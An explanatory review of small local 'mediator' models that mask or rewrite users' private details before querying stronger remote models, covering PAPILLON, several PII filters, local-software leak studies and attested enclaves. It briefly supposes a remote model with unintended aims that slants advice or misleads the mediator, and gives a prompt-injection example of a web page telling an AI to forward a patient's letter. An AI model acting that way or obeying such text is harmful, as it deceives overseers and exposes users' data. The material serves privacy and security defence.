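# Small trusted local models as intermediaries between users and powerful remote models

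## A small trusted model between the user and a stronger one

Most people use the strongest AI models by sending requests over a network to computers run by the model's owner or a cloud company, where the requests arrive as readable text. A user who dislikes this can run a second, weaker language model (the *mediator*) on a laptop or phone and pass the traffic to and from the stronger model (the *remote model*) through it. The mediator may strip names out of a request, answer outsiders' questions on the user's behalf, read web pages and messages that might contain traps, or check the remote model's replies.

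A *trusted* model is one that the user assumes will act in their interest and keep their data private. The user assumes this of the mediator but not of the remote model, so the weaker model has to guard the user against the stronger one. How much this matters depends on the *capability gap*, which is the difference in ability between the two models on the task that the mediation requires. A small model may detect a phone number as well as a large one does but still be very bad at judging a long proof.

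### One request, three routes

Suppose a patient types: "I'm Joan Pritchard, 67. Dr Amin replaced my left hip on 3 March, I take warfarin, and I row with the over-60s crew in Hexham. When can I get back in the boat?"

She can send the message unchanged. The remote model then has everything it needs for a good answer, but the provider can link her name to her operation and medication.

She can also ask a model on her own laptop, so nothing leaves the house. Hazy Research's *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), a Stanford group's look back at its work on local models, reports that the best local models' win rate against frontier models (the most capable of their day) rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. The group also found that local models could handle 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning questions. That second figure overstates what the patient can expect, because it counts a question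 if any one of the local models in the study gets it right, while she has only one model and no answer key to check it against.

The remaining option is a mediator, which tries to get her the remote model's answer without revealing her details to the remote side. The simplest version replaces each *personal identifier* (a name, number or similar string that points to a person) with a *placeholder* such as PERSON_1, then swaps the real values back in when the answer returns. The remote model would then read that PERSON_1, 67, had a hip replacement on DATE_1 and rows with the over-60s crew in TOWN_1.

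That message no longer includes the date, which was useful because the advice depends on how many weeks have passed since the surgery, and it still includes Joan's age and rowing crew. These are *quasi-identifiers*, details that are harmless alone but enough in combination to single someone out. A mediator can do better by rewriting the whole question: "When can someone in their late sixties, seven weeks after a hip replacement and on a blood thinner, start rowing again?" Researchers score such attempts on leakage and utility. *Leakage* is the share of the private items that reach the remote model. If Joan counts six items as private (her name, the surgeon's, the date, the town, her age and the crew), the placeholder version leaks two of them, or a third. *Utility* is how well the task is done when a mediator is used. PAPILLON, an early system of this kind, defines its task as keeping utility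 high and leakage low.

### What else a mediator does

A mediator also has to handle requests that come in from others. Many models now work as *agents*, acting in steps by calling tools such as search, email or a file system, and they deal with other parties as they work. A clinic's booking agent may ask Joan's agent for her date of birth, which it needs, and then for her employer, which it doesn't. The mediator holds her private file and has to decide what to disclose in response to each question. Skill at rewriting the user's requests helps little here. The mediator needs to judge what information each purpose requires, and to keep to its decision when the other side asks again in different words.

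Incoming text poses another problem, *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in a page, file or message so that a model reading it takes it as an instruction. For example, a physiotherapy page might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to forward the patient's discharge letter to some address. A mediator can read the page first and pass on only the facts, or it can act as a detector and block pages that look suspicious. A detector is measured by its *recall*, the share of planted texts it catches, and its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless texts it flags. Both matter because attacks are rare. With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, a detector that checks ten planted texts and 1,000 harmless ones will catch nine or ten of the planted texts and flag about twenty of the harmless ones.

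Finally, the mediator can check answers and proposed actions before they take effect. Some checks are much harder than others. If the remote model proposes an email to an address Joan has never used, a small model or ten lines of ordinary code can detect that. Checking whether a twelve-week rehabilitation plan is safe for someone on warfarin is harder because it is a medical question, and Joan went to the remote model because her own was not good enough at medical questions.

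### Three adversaries

Papers on mediators often speak of "privacy" or "security" without saying against whom. Three quite different parties can be on the other side.

An *honest-but-curious* provider follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn all it can from what it sees. It answers Joan's question properly, but it also keeps the text and can compare it with her other requests or with public records, using a model far stronger than her mediator. The mediator can't change the text once it is sent, so the provider can try to recover a hidden detail as many times as it likes, even years later.

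A hostile third party outside the arrangement plants the instruction in the physiotherapy page or runs the agent that asks for the employer's name. The attack works through the provider and the remote model, even though they may not be at fault. The attacker can try different wordings until one works.

Another risk is that training has left the remote model itself with aims its developers did not intend. It might slant its advice, propose actions that serve those aims, or write text that misleads the mediator. *AI control* is research on limiting the harm a possibly misaligned model can do, often by having a weaker trusted model monitor it.

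A defence against one of these parties can be useless against another. Removing Joan's name from the request doesn't protect against a planted instruction. A system built for an honest-but-curious provider also relies, by definition, on the provider returning honest answers.

### How large the gap is now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. That remains the newest figure for consumer hardware on its *Open-weight models* page. The group warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because makers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

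More recent estimates for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone may download, are more favorable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored at a level the proprietary model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions.

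The best open-weight models do not fit on a personal device, however, so none of this measures the lag of a local mediator. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights alone would fill about 1,400 gigabytes. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems*, a benchmark of models on phones, includes only models that fit into 8 gigabytes after compression, and runs them on current flagship phones with 12 gigabytes of memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that frontier-scale models will stay in data centres for the foreseeable future. It describes a hybrid as the realistic arrangement, with small models on the device and harder queries going to the cloud, as in Apple's products.

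A lag in months is a poor guide to whether a mediator can do a given job. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) examines command-line work, where an agent configures systems, repairs software and processes data. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the best frontier systems complete 87.4% of tasks, and the strongest small models 28.8%. To investigate this gap, the paper compares two models of nine billion parameters, about the upper limit for a consumer device, with GLM-5.2, a much stronger open-weight model. Extra attempts helped the small models a great deal. On an easier benchmark, the better of the two solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in 32 tries, more than GLM-5.2 solved in a single try (72.8%).

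But the small models were worse than GLM-5.2 at recognising a correct solution. Suvarna and colleagues took 32 attempts at each task by one of the small models, Qwen3.5-9B, and had each model pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. Random picks were right 42.0% of the time, and perfect picks would have been right 85.0% of the time. The small models were right 54.2% and 55.4% of the time, and GLM-5.2 was right 64.6% of the time. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of its 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes. On another, it estimated an 88% chance of success beforehand but failed all 32 times.

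These results are discouraging for a mediator, because checking is one of its jobs and it constantly needs to know when to send a question on to a stronger model. They probably understate the gap to the best remote models, which outperform GLM-5.2. However, the checkers could only read a record of each attempt, and a mediator that can run its own tests might do better. The results also may not carry over from shell commands to questions about hip replacements.

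Models small enough to run on a phone may not be reliable even at simple tasks. *Less Is More* (2026), an engineering account of a mobile word game, describes how models with fewer than three billion parameters can fail when asked for output in JSON, a standard format for structured data. They may translate the field names into another language, stop halfway, or return well-formed JSON with the wrong values. A cloud model almost always gets the format right. A mediator that has to produce a table of placeholders and restore every one correctly can't make many such errors and still work.

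### What "trusted" assumes

Trusting a mediator requires at least three assumptions beyond the fact that it runs on the user's own device: that no attacker controls the device, that the software around the model does not keep or expose what passes through it, and that the model itself is not disposed to behave badly.

The last assumption gets the least attention. Almost all users download their mediator from a company rather than train it, and they cannot tell from its billions of parameters how it will behave in every case. Cutting network access contains the risk from a model that only answers questions locally, but a mediator writes the messages that go out, so a faulty or tampered one could include information it should have removed.

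In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested the assumption about software. Their framework, LLAnalyzer, follows a prompt through llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, and through two consumer applications, LM Studio and Ollama. They used four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, about the size a mediator would have. They put a new random identifier in each test prompt, then searched for it wherever it should no longer have been accessible. They distinguished four boundaries where a prompt can escape.

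| Boundary | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity: loading the model file | Hand-made malformed files, and 24 hours of automated ones (over 12 million runs) | No crash; no malformed model loaded |
| Lifetime: working memory after the answer | Memory snapshots, including one after twelve users in turn | 13 or 14 readable copies per prompt; text from 11 of the 12 users recoverable |
| Persistence: files on disk | Search of logs and other files under default settings | LM Studio's log still held prompts days later; nothing found for Ollama |
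| Isolation: several clients on one server | One client tries to load another's saved conversation, each with a valid key | Succeeded in 200 of 200 trials |

Users can fix the LM Studio failure by turning off one logging option and restarting, but data left in memory is harder to remove. When Ibrahim and colleagues patched the program to wipe selected data after use, the amount of recoverable text fell by 69%, but they could still recover something from the same 11 users. The software makes copies at many stages, and the patch wiped only some of them. Moving part of the computation to a graphics card did not help either. After they shut down the server process, they found no more copies in the memory they examined.

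The isolation flaw in llama.cpp occurs only when an option that lets the server save conversations is on. The program checked that a client had a valid key, but not whether the requested conversation belonged to that client. A separate leak doesn't require saved conversations. When two prompts begin alike, servers reuse earlier work and start the second reply sooner. With Qwen3.5-9B, the reply started after 47 milliseconds instead of 1,150. A client can guess the opening of someone else's prompt and learn from the delay whether the guess was right.

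Joan's exposure depends on her setup. The memory and disk findings concern other programs running under her user account, such as a browser extension or an editor plug-in. The isolation findings matter if she shares a server with a family or a clinic. In both cases the exposed text is the unmasked original, which the mediator was supposed to protect. The study also counted 32,723 Ollama servers reachable from the public internet on 4 July 2026, so many "local" models are open to strangers.

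Still, the researchers saw no prompt leave the machine in 205 monitored Ollama sessions or in a corresponding test of LM Studio, which supports the central promise of local processing. The clean result for model files covers only files built to break the loader, so a well-formed file containing a badly behaved model would pass.

### Attested hardware instead of a mediator

A rival approach sends the full request and uses *confidential computing* to prevent the remote computer's operator from reading it. The processor sets up an *enclave*, a region whose memory it encrypts, and then proves to the user that it is genuine and runs the expected code. This proof, called *attestation*, uses a key that the manufacturer burned into the chip.

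*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a prototype for chat. The user's device and the enclave agree on a fresh key for each session. The device then asks for attestation of both the main processor and the graphics processor, an Nvidia H100, and checks the enclave's software against a published fingerprint. It sends the encrypted prompt only after these checks pass. The enclave decrypts the prompt, answers it and encrypts the answer. A counter in each message stops an attacker from replaying old messages. The prototype is fast because, unlike schemes that compute on encrypted data, it lets the model work on unencrypted text inside the enclave.

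Attestation adds 2 to 6 seconds at the start of a chat. After that, most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between the two processors, and it shrinks as the model grows because computation takes up more of the time. At the loads typical of online chat, Biderman and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 28.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 4.6% for one with 8 billion. For a model with 32 billion, the server handled 0.3% fewer queries per second, averaged over different loads. They timed nothing larger, so these results may not apply to a frontier model spread over many processors.

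The user must still trust the device at home, as well as Nvidia and AMD, who make the chips and their firmware. The demonstration also required trust in Microsoft's Azure cloud, because it ran on Azure's closed software, and the code has had no security audit. If all of these are trustworthy and the owner of the model Joan wants offers it in this form, she could leave the name, the date and the rowing crew in her question and get an equally useful answer. The enclave hides her text from the operator, but it doesn't protect her against an instruction planted in a web page or a remote model with aims of its own, which would still read her message inside the enclave.

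## Masking personal details before a prompt leaves the device

Masking doesn't require the cooperation of the remote model's owner, because the model answers whatever prompt it receives. An enclave, by contrast, helps Joan only if the owner offers one. The mediator that does the masking is usually a small classifier that marks stretches of text as private and cannot hold a conversation. Its makers assume that the device is trusted and the provider is honest but curious.

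### Two released filters

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 as a free download. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them on each *token* (a word or piece of a word), so it can run on a laptop or in a browser. OpenAI (2026) trained it to find eight kinds of text: personal names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The definitions cover private individuals, so the filter should not mask a company's switchboard number.

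OpenAI's announcement reports that the filter had a recall of 98.0% on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages. Precision, the share of flagged text that the benchmark labels private, was 94.0%. OpenAI then had a stronger model review the text that the filter had flagged but the benchmark had not. After this review, OpenAI stopped counting about 10,000 of these apparent errors, which raised precision to 96.8% and left recall almost unchanged. OpenAI didn't make a similar correction for details the filter had missed, because the reviewing model agreed with human reviewers on only 85% of those cases.

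OpenAI warns that the filter does not guarantee anonymity. It can miss uncommon names, names that follow regional customs, and passwords in unfamiliar formats. Users can't change what it counts as private without retraining it. For medical, legal and financial text, OpenAI recommends keeping a human reviewer.

The US government's National Design Studio released Rampart two months later. *Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026) criticizes Privacy Filter for its size, since a 2.8-gigabyte download takes about 38 minutes on a slow connection. Rampart takes up 14.7 megabytes and runs inside a web page. The model card for National Design Studio's *Rampart* lists 17 types of detail, including names, street lines and passport numbers, plus three more that only fixed rules handle: social security numbers, payment cards and IP addresses. By default, Rampart lets city, state and postcode through.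 It doesn't treat dates, ages or income as private, because an assistant often needs them.

Rampart removed 98.4% of the 131,707 private terms in 30,000 test messages across seven languages, missing 2,082. Privacy Filter scored 97.4% on the same messages. The comparison favours Rampart because it was trained on about 1.4 million other rows of the same template-generated corpus. Its makers present it as a first line of defence for people who type their own details in good faith. It supports only languages in the Latin script, does not try to detect combinations of details that could identify someone, and catches only about 68% of government-style identifiers such as case and licence numbers.

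These recall figures count only the kinds of detail each filter is designed to remove. In Joan's question about rowing, Rampart would remove her name and the surgeon's but leave her age, the date of the operation, the town and the crew. She counted all six as private, so the filter would leak two thirds of them even if it worked exactly as designed.

### From message to placeholder and back

Masking suits some requests better than others. Suppose Joan types, "Write to Dr Amin from Joan Pritchard, phone 01632 960 123, asking to move my check-up." The remote model can write that letter without any of the real values.

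The classifier first reads the whole message and scores every token against every label. Privacy Filter has 33 labels. One is for ordinary text, and each of the eight categories has four, which mark a token as the beginning, inside or end of a stretch of private text, or as a complete stretch. If each word is one token, the classifier should label "Joan" as the beginning of a name, "Pritchard" as the end of one, and "Amin" as a complete name.

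Next, the program joins the labels into spans. Privacy Filter uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the highest-scoring valid sequence of labels, because picking the best label for each token separately can produce invalid sequences, such as one where a span ends without having begun. Users can adjust the algorithm to start and extend private spans more readily, which raises recall but masks more harmless text.

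The program then swaps each span for a placeholder. In OpenAI's published example, an email from Maya Chen to Jordan, both names become the same label, so a program could not tell from a reply which name belonged where. (The example also masks a product launch date, although OpenAI's definition covers only dates that identify a private person.) Rampart numbers its placeholders and keeps them the same throughout a conversation. Joan's request would leave the device as roughly "Write to Dr PERSON_1 from PERSON_2, phone PHONE_1, asking to move my check-up".

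The table that links placeholders to real values stays on the device. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) keep it only in working memory and discard it after each request. If the program crashes, the answer stays masked, which they prefer to leaving a list of secrets on disk. Chalasani, Papernot and colleagues (2026) object that such tables grow with every user. That growth matters for a company serving millions of people, but hardly for a single laptop.

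When the answer comes back, the program restores the real values, and "Dear Dr PERSON_1" becomes "Dear Dr Amin". Chat programs commonly send the earlier conversation along with each new message, so the mediator has to keep two histories, a restored one for Joan to read and a masked one to send. If it kept only the restored history, her follow-up question would reveal the details masked in her first message.

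### What rules catch and what learning adds

Fixed rules work well on text with a recognisable format, which names lack. An email address has an @ sign and a domain, and a payment card number must pass the Luhn checksum, a calculation on its digits that most random numbers fail.

*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) measures what each kind of detector contributes to a masking program of the same name, which runs three detectors in turn on the user's device. On 1,060 synthetic queries, the program's rules alone found 48.7% of the private values, with a precision of 98.1%. Adding an off-the-shelf recogniser of names and places raised recall to 95.1%, mostly by finding names of people, places and organisations, of which the rules had found almost none. A third detector, a language model with 66 million parameters, raised recall to 96.6%.

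Rules still work better for formats that someone has specified in advance. Agyemang and colleagues found that their detector, which combined rules with a name recogniser, missed 79.8% of employee numbers. After they added one pattern, EMP followed by four to six digits, it missed none.

Rampart's published descriptions differ on which personal details its rules detect and which its learned part detects. In their announcement, Groot and Coristine write that the rules handle phone numbers, bank routing numbers and government IDs. According to the model card, the learned part handles these because they carry no checksum. A developer who relied on the announcement would wrongly expect the rules to catch them.

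Checksums also miss card numbers that contain typos. If Joan mistypes one digit of her card number, the number fails the test, but the other fifteen digits are still hers. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) therefore trained a 141-million-parameter detector to flag anything the text presents as a card number, whether or not it is valid. They set each detector's threshold so that, for each category, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At these thresholds, their model had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons with larger models, and it processed about ten times as many inputs per second as Privacy Filter. A version with 307 million parameters improved average recall by less than one percentage point.

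For identifiers with a clear form or a clear context, a more capable model adds little. Training data and definitions matter much more, and they also affect the published scores. When Hsu and Berlin scored the same outputs of their model against two sets of labels, recall on social security numbers was 92.3% with their own labels and 23.7% with the benchmark's original labels. The original labels often count a string as a particular kind of number when nothing in the sentence indicates that kind. One example is an instruction to bring "your YV9022888", which the benchmark labels as a passport number.

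### Accuracy away from the benchmark

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter on 32 benchmarks without further training. Recall was 84.9% on a general set of synthetic personal data, 81.8% on synthetic medical questions and 49.0% on English financial documents. Uppala counted a detection as correct only if its boundaries matched exactly, so a name masked with one character too few counts as a miss, and the true exposure is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Performance also varied by type of detail. In English customer-support messages, the filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.975 for email addresses and 0.394 for personal names.

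For comparison, Uppala gave some of the same texts to GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. GPT-4o's recall on the medical questions was 94.9%, so there is a capability gap in that domain. Additional training can apparently close such gaps. When OpenAI trained Privacy Filter on a tenth of the available examples from the same collection of medical and legal questions, its F1 score on that collection rose from 0.545 to 0.962. But few private users have labelled examples of their own.

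The evidence on other scripts conflicts. Uppala found an F1 of 0.038 for Farsi and 0.027 for Ukrainian, close to complete failure. Those tests used names in news and encyclopaedia text, where a filter for *private* persons may be right to leave some names unmasked. In OpenAI's own synthetic tests, recall was 85.6% for Arabic and 89.0% for Russian. Neither experiment used messages that real people had typed in those languages. *REDACT* (2026), which presents a benchmark with 51 types of personal information in 25 languages, argues that high overall scores routinely hide severe failures on particular types.

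### Ten identifiers in one prompt

A filter with 96% recall can still leak often when prompts contain several identifiers. If it catches each identifier with probability *r*, and its misses are independent, it masks all *n* identifiers in a prompt with probability *r*ⁿ. At 96% recall and ten identifiers, that is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, so about one prompt in three would leak at least one identifier. Rampart's 98.4% recall would give 85%. Masking every identifier in 95% of such prompts would require recall of about 99.5%.

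Real misses are correlated because they have common causes. The clearest evidence comes from a test of Rampart on 1,875 messages, in which the developers changed only the name and kept the surrounding text the same. Recall was 99.9% for English, Spanish, French and German names. When names were written in their own non-Latin scripts, recall was 45.6% for Japanese, 8.8% for Chinese, 4.8% for Arabic and 2.4% for Russian. If someone types a family's names in Cyrillic, the filter will probably miss nearly all of them, and miss them again in the next message.

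Layout has a similar effect. Privacy Filter caught 91.9% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home number is" came first, 57.4% when the phrase came afterwards, and 31.8% when the number stood alone. It is therefore likely to miss many of the numbers in a pasted column of bare numbers. Extra spaces inside identifiers cut recall to 63.1% across all categories. OpenAI also tested messages that announce a code word for an account number and give the number much later. The filter missed the number more often when the two were further apart.

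With ten identifiers per prompt and an average recall of 96%, the share of clean prompts could range from 60%, if the filter never misses more than one identifier in a prompt, to 96%, if it misses all ten whenever it fails. The average would still be 96% if recall were 99% on 95% of prompts and 39% on the other 5%, perhaps because of their script or layout. About 86% of prompts would then go out clean, compared with 66% if misses were independent, but each difficult prompt would expose about six of its ten identifiers. If the difficult prompts all came from the same few users, the filter would give those users little protection.

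### False values instead of placeholders

SurrogateShield replaces private values with realistic false ones. "Sarah Mitchell" becomes "Ashley Wise", and a social security number becomes another number in the right format. The remote model receives an ordinary sentence, and nothing in it marks where the private details were.

Restoring the originals is harder with false values than with placeholders, because a false name can also occur naturally in the answer. The program first looks for the complete false value and replaces it with the original. If it can't find "Ashley Wise", it looks for "Ashley" or "Wise" separately, then for near matches. Once it has restored a full name, it doesn't search for the parts, since that could change "Ashley County" to "Sarah County".

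Jathanna compared this method with the placeholders of Presidio, Microsoft's open-source masking tool. Across 1,123 queries, those masked with false values were 94.85% similar to the originals, and those masked with placeholders were 81.59% similar, as measured by BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts. Jathanna did not score the answers to the masked queries. Some of the difference comes from Presidio's detector, which treated every date as private, so about half of what it flagged as birth dates were something else.

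A plausible false value can still spoil an answer. For example, SurrogateShield may replace a person's gender, which could matter a great deal in a medical question but hardly change the similarity score. Jathanna recognized this problem with places, so when someone asks for a pharmacy near an address, the program only shifts the house number by two to eight to keep the answer sensible. For queries about subjects such as HIV, abortion or immigration, it replaces the full address even if that makes the answer less useful.

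Jathanna also tested whether a model could recover the hidden values. In a trial of 100 queries, Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, was told that a masking program was in use and which types of value it had replaced. The model recovered 3 of 196 values (1.53%), one name and two places, from the placeholder versions and none from the versions with false values. Jathanna suggests that placeholders show an attacker where to guess. This is plausible, but a difference of three is too small to establish it, and zero successes in 196 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Jathanna also argues that a stronger attacker would do no better, because a random false name contains no information about the real one. However, the rest of the sentence can still contain information about the person, which stronger models can use to re-identify them.

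SurrogateShield's reported leak rate of zero calls for similar caution. The check counted a leak only when a complete private value appeared in the outgoing text, so a surname left from a half-masked name would not count. Under a stricter standard that required an exact match, the three detectors together missed 77 of 2,282 values.

### Eight techniques on one benchmark

Agyemang and colleagues consider masking alongside its alternatives. Their threat model is a cloud provider that logs requests, may train on them and may have to hand them over to a court, but does not target individual users. They don't try to hide the timing or number of requests, or anything already in the provider's billing records.

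The evaluation uses 1,300 synthetic prompts built from templates, with 4,014 sensitive items labelled in them. The prompts fall into four groups: prose with personal details, configuration files with passwords and keys, descriptions that identify someone without naming them, and proprietary code. An item counts as leaked if the outgoing text contains all of it or a fragment of at least four characters.

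Four of the eight techniques run on ordinary hardware. With these, the mediator can answer the request locally, replace personal details with placeholders, rephrase the text with a small language model, or randomly swap some words for similar ones.

| What the mediator does | Personal prose | Passwords and keys | Implied identity | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders, rules only | 81.2% | 52.1% | 100% | 90.5% |
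| Placeholders, rules and name recogniser | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| The same, plus word noise | 17.6% | 30.3% | 95.0% | 51.7% |
| The same without noise, plus rephrasing | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| Local answers where possible, rest unmasked | 6.3% | 24.2% | 46.8% | 59.9% |
| Local answers, placeholders | 1.2% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 38.1% |
| Local answers, placeholders and rephrasing | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

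The remaining four methods need special infrastructure. An enclave receives the full text, so its leakage on this measure is 100%, and the hardware provides the protection. Split inference runs the first layers of the model on the device and sends only their numerical output. Homomorphic encryption computes on encrypted data, and secret sharing divides the input among several servers that must not collude. These last three methods have zero leakage by construction, but Agyemang and colleagues only simulated them. They estimate that homomorphic encryption slows a model of useful size at least 10,000-fold.

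They recommend the combination in the last row: answer locally where possible, then mask and rephrase the rest. Its 0.6% leakage for personal prose comes mostly from the first step, because a three-billion-parameter classifier rated 94.4% of those prompts easy enough to answer on the device. Of the private items in the prompts sent out, roughly a tenth still leaked, not much better than the 13.9% for masking and rephrasing everything. For code the share was about half. The privacy figure would look just as good if the classifier kept too many prompts on the device. The study did not measure the quality of the local answers, and small models are unreliable at detecting whether they have solved a task.

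Masking made the answers worse. When a small model answered the masked and unmasked versions of a prompt, a judge preferred the unmasked version's answer in 75 to 80% of cases. The samples were small, at most 50 prompts per test, and the preference rate doesn't measure how much worse the other answer was. PAPILLON also found that plain redaction lowers answer quality.

Agyemang and colleagues propose choosing among the techniques by the share of sensitive items that a user will allow to leak verbatim. If the user will allow none, they advise answering locally, using an enclave for what remains, or not sending the request. They advise the full combination of techniques for a limit of up to 5%, and placeholders alone for up to 25%. Placeholders take less than 50 milliseconds, while rephrasing takes around two seconds. By the researchers' own figures, the rule is too lenient for code, where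 the full combination leaked 12.3% of sensitive items verbatim and placeholders alone leaked 42.8%.

None of the text-changing methods worked when identity was implied by context, as in a test description of a finance chief whose wife works at a competitor. Agyemang and colleagues gave a judge model the masked text and the correct answer, and asked whether the text still identified the same person or organisation. The judge's answer was yes for 19 of 20 texts with placeholders and for all 20 rephrased texts. Its task was easier than an outsider's would be, because it had the correct answer. Still, the small model had kept the relationships between the people, because the request depended on them.

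Hu, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference*, explain why a better detector can't fully solve this. Their example is a 67-year-old patient, much like Joan, who names a hospital, a recent heart procedure and a daily medicine. Recall on phone numbers can approach 100% because they have a limited set of formats. Whether an age and an operation identify someone depends on what the reader already knows, so a detector's recall on such details has no fixed value. Joan's rowing crew, for example, may be enough to identify her to someone with the club's membership list, but not to most people.

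## Rewriting the user's question: PAPILLON

A mediator can also rewrite Joan's whole question to leave out the rowing crew, instead of masking parts of her message. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a research task with a public benchmark, and researchers usually compare later systems of this kind with PAPILLON.

Li and colleagues call the task *privacy-conscious delegation*. The aim is to get the best possible answer while revealing as few private items as possible to the remote model. They worry that a provider may train on users' requests or expose them in a data breach. They don't defend against someone who actively tries to reconstruct a request, or try to hide what the user wants done, which is a separate problem.

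### Two local steps

The local model runs twice for each request. First, as the *prompt creator*, it reads the request and writes a new prompt. The remote model receives only this prompt and answers it. Then, as the *information aggregator*, the local model uses the original request and the remote answer to write the final reply.

For Joan, the first step might produce the question about someone in their late sixties, seven weeks after a hip replacement. The second would turn the remote model's general advice into a reply about her own operation and boat. The local model has to work out how the advice applies to her, because it has no table of placeholders to swap back.

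The two steps differ only in their instructions. Li and colleagues wrote a first version of these by hand, then used *prompt optimisation*, in which a program tries many wordings and keeps the one that scores best. The score adds points for good final answers and well-formed prompts, and subtracts points for leakage. The program ran 200 trials for each local model, using 300 sample requests, and left the model's weights unchanged.

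### How PAPILLON measures leakage and quality

The benchmark, PUPA, contains 901 requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of ChatGPT or GPT-4 agreed to share. Li and colleagues selected job and visa applications, financial and corporate matters, and quoted emails and messages. They kept 237 requests for testing, with an average of three private items each, and the other 664 for development. GPT-4o-mini identified the private items by redacting each request.

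If *q′* is the prompt sent to the remote model and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the private items in the original request, leakage is

Leak(*q′*) = (1/*n*) · Σ *J*(*q′*, *p*ⱼ)

where *J* is 1 if a judge model finds the item in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. All items count equally, so a nationality weighs as much as a full name.

To assess quality, the judge compares the system's answer with the reply ChatGPT or GPT-4 gave in the original conversation. Judge models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so Li and colleagues ask twice whether the first answer is at least as good as the second, swapping the order the second time. The test is lenient because the system fails only if the judge prefers the original reply both times. It gets credit for two yeses, which count as a tie, and for two noes, which contradict each other.

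Li and colleagues paid participants to compare 50 pairs of answers. The participants agreed with 70.8% of the quality judge's verdicts that the stored reply was better and with 65.4% of its verdicts that it was not. Agreement with the leakage judge was higher, with most participants agreeing on 43 of 50 prompts. In five of the other seven, the judge had flagged a leak where most participants saw none.

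### What delegation gained

The best version of PAPILLON used Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters, as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one. Both date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

| How the system handles the 237 test requests | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini receives the full request | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini receives a redacted request | 77.2% | 0% |
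| Llama 3.1 8B answers alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |

Even when GPT-4o-mini receives the full request, it scores below 100% because the judge compares its answers with another model's stored replies. Redaction gave worse results than not using the remote model.

PAPILLON closed about 60% of the gap between the local and the remote model, gaining 4.0 of 6.7 points. But four points on 237 requests is only nine or ten answers, and the judge is unreliable enough that the true share could be quite different. The gain also came with 7.5% leakage, whereas the local model alone would have leaked nothing.

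With the original handwritten instructions, the same pair of models scored 71.8% and leaked 17.4%. This score is almost ten points below that of the local model alone, so consulting a stronger model can make answers worse if the mediator does it badly.

The choice of remote model made little difference within PAPILLON. Li and colleagues sent the same rewritten prompts to four remote models. Given the full requests, the weakest, GPT-3.5-turbo, scored 64.3%, and the strongest, GPT-4-turbo, scored 91.0%. Inside PAPILLON, they scored 83.8% and 87.4%. Because the local model writes both the question and the final reply, it can make up for a weak remote model, but it also keeps the user from getting the full benefit of a strong one.

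### Larger mediators and leakage

Li and colleagues tried six local models, all with GPT-4o-mini as the remote model. The table gives their scores before and after prompt optimisation.

| Local model | Parameters | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 41.2% → 58.0% | 27.8% → 39.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 57.3% → 60.9% | 23.8% → 24.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 75.7% → 77.6% | 36.9% → 11.9% |
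| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 71.8% → 79.3% | 30.9% → 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 71.8% → 85.5% | 17.4% → 7.5% |
| Mistral Small | 22 billion | 85.3% → 85.3% | 30.3% → 27.4% |

The smallest model was a poor mediator. Better instructions improved its answers, but it also leaked more private items. Above seven billion parameters, size explains little of the difference between models. Mistral Small wrote answers as good as those of Llama 3.1 8B but leaked more than three times as much. Li and colleagues read its prompts and found that it left out people's names more reliably than nationalities and company names. It also leaked more when the details belonged to someone other than the user, such as in a text the user wanted translated.

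### When the rewrite changes the question

In one of PAPILLON's successes, a man asks for a cold-call script that includes his name and that of his courier company. The local model writes a prompt for a script in which a caller introduces himself and his company and briefly explains the benefits of their services. The remote model returns a template with blanks, and the local model fills in the two names. The result is arguably better than the stored reply, which treats the man as the person receiving the call.

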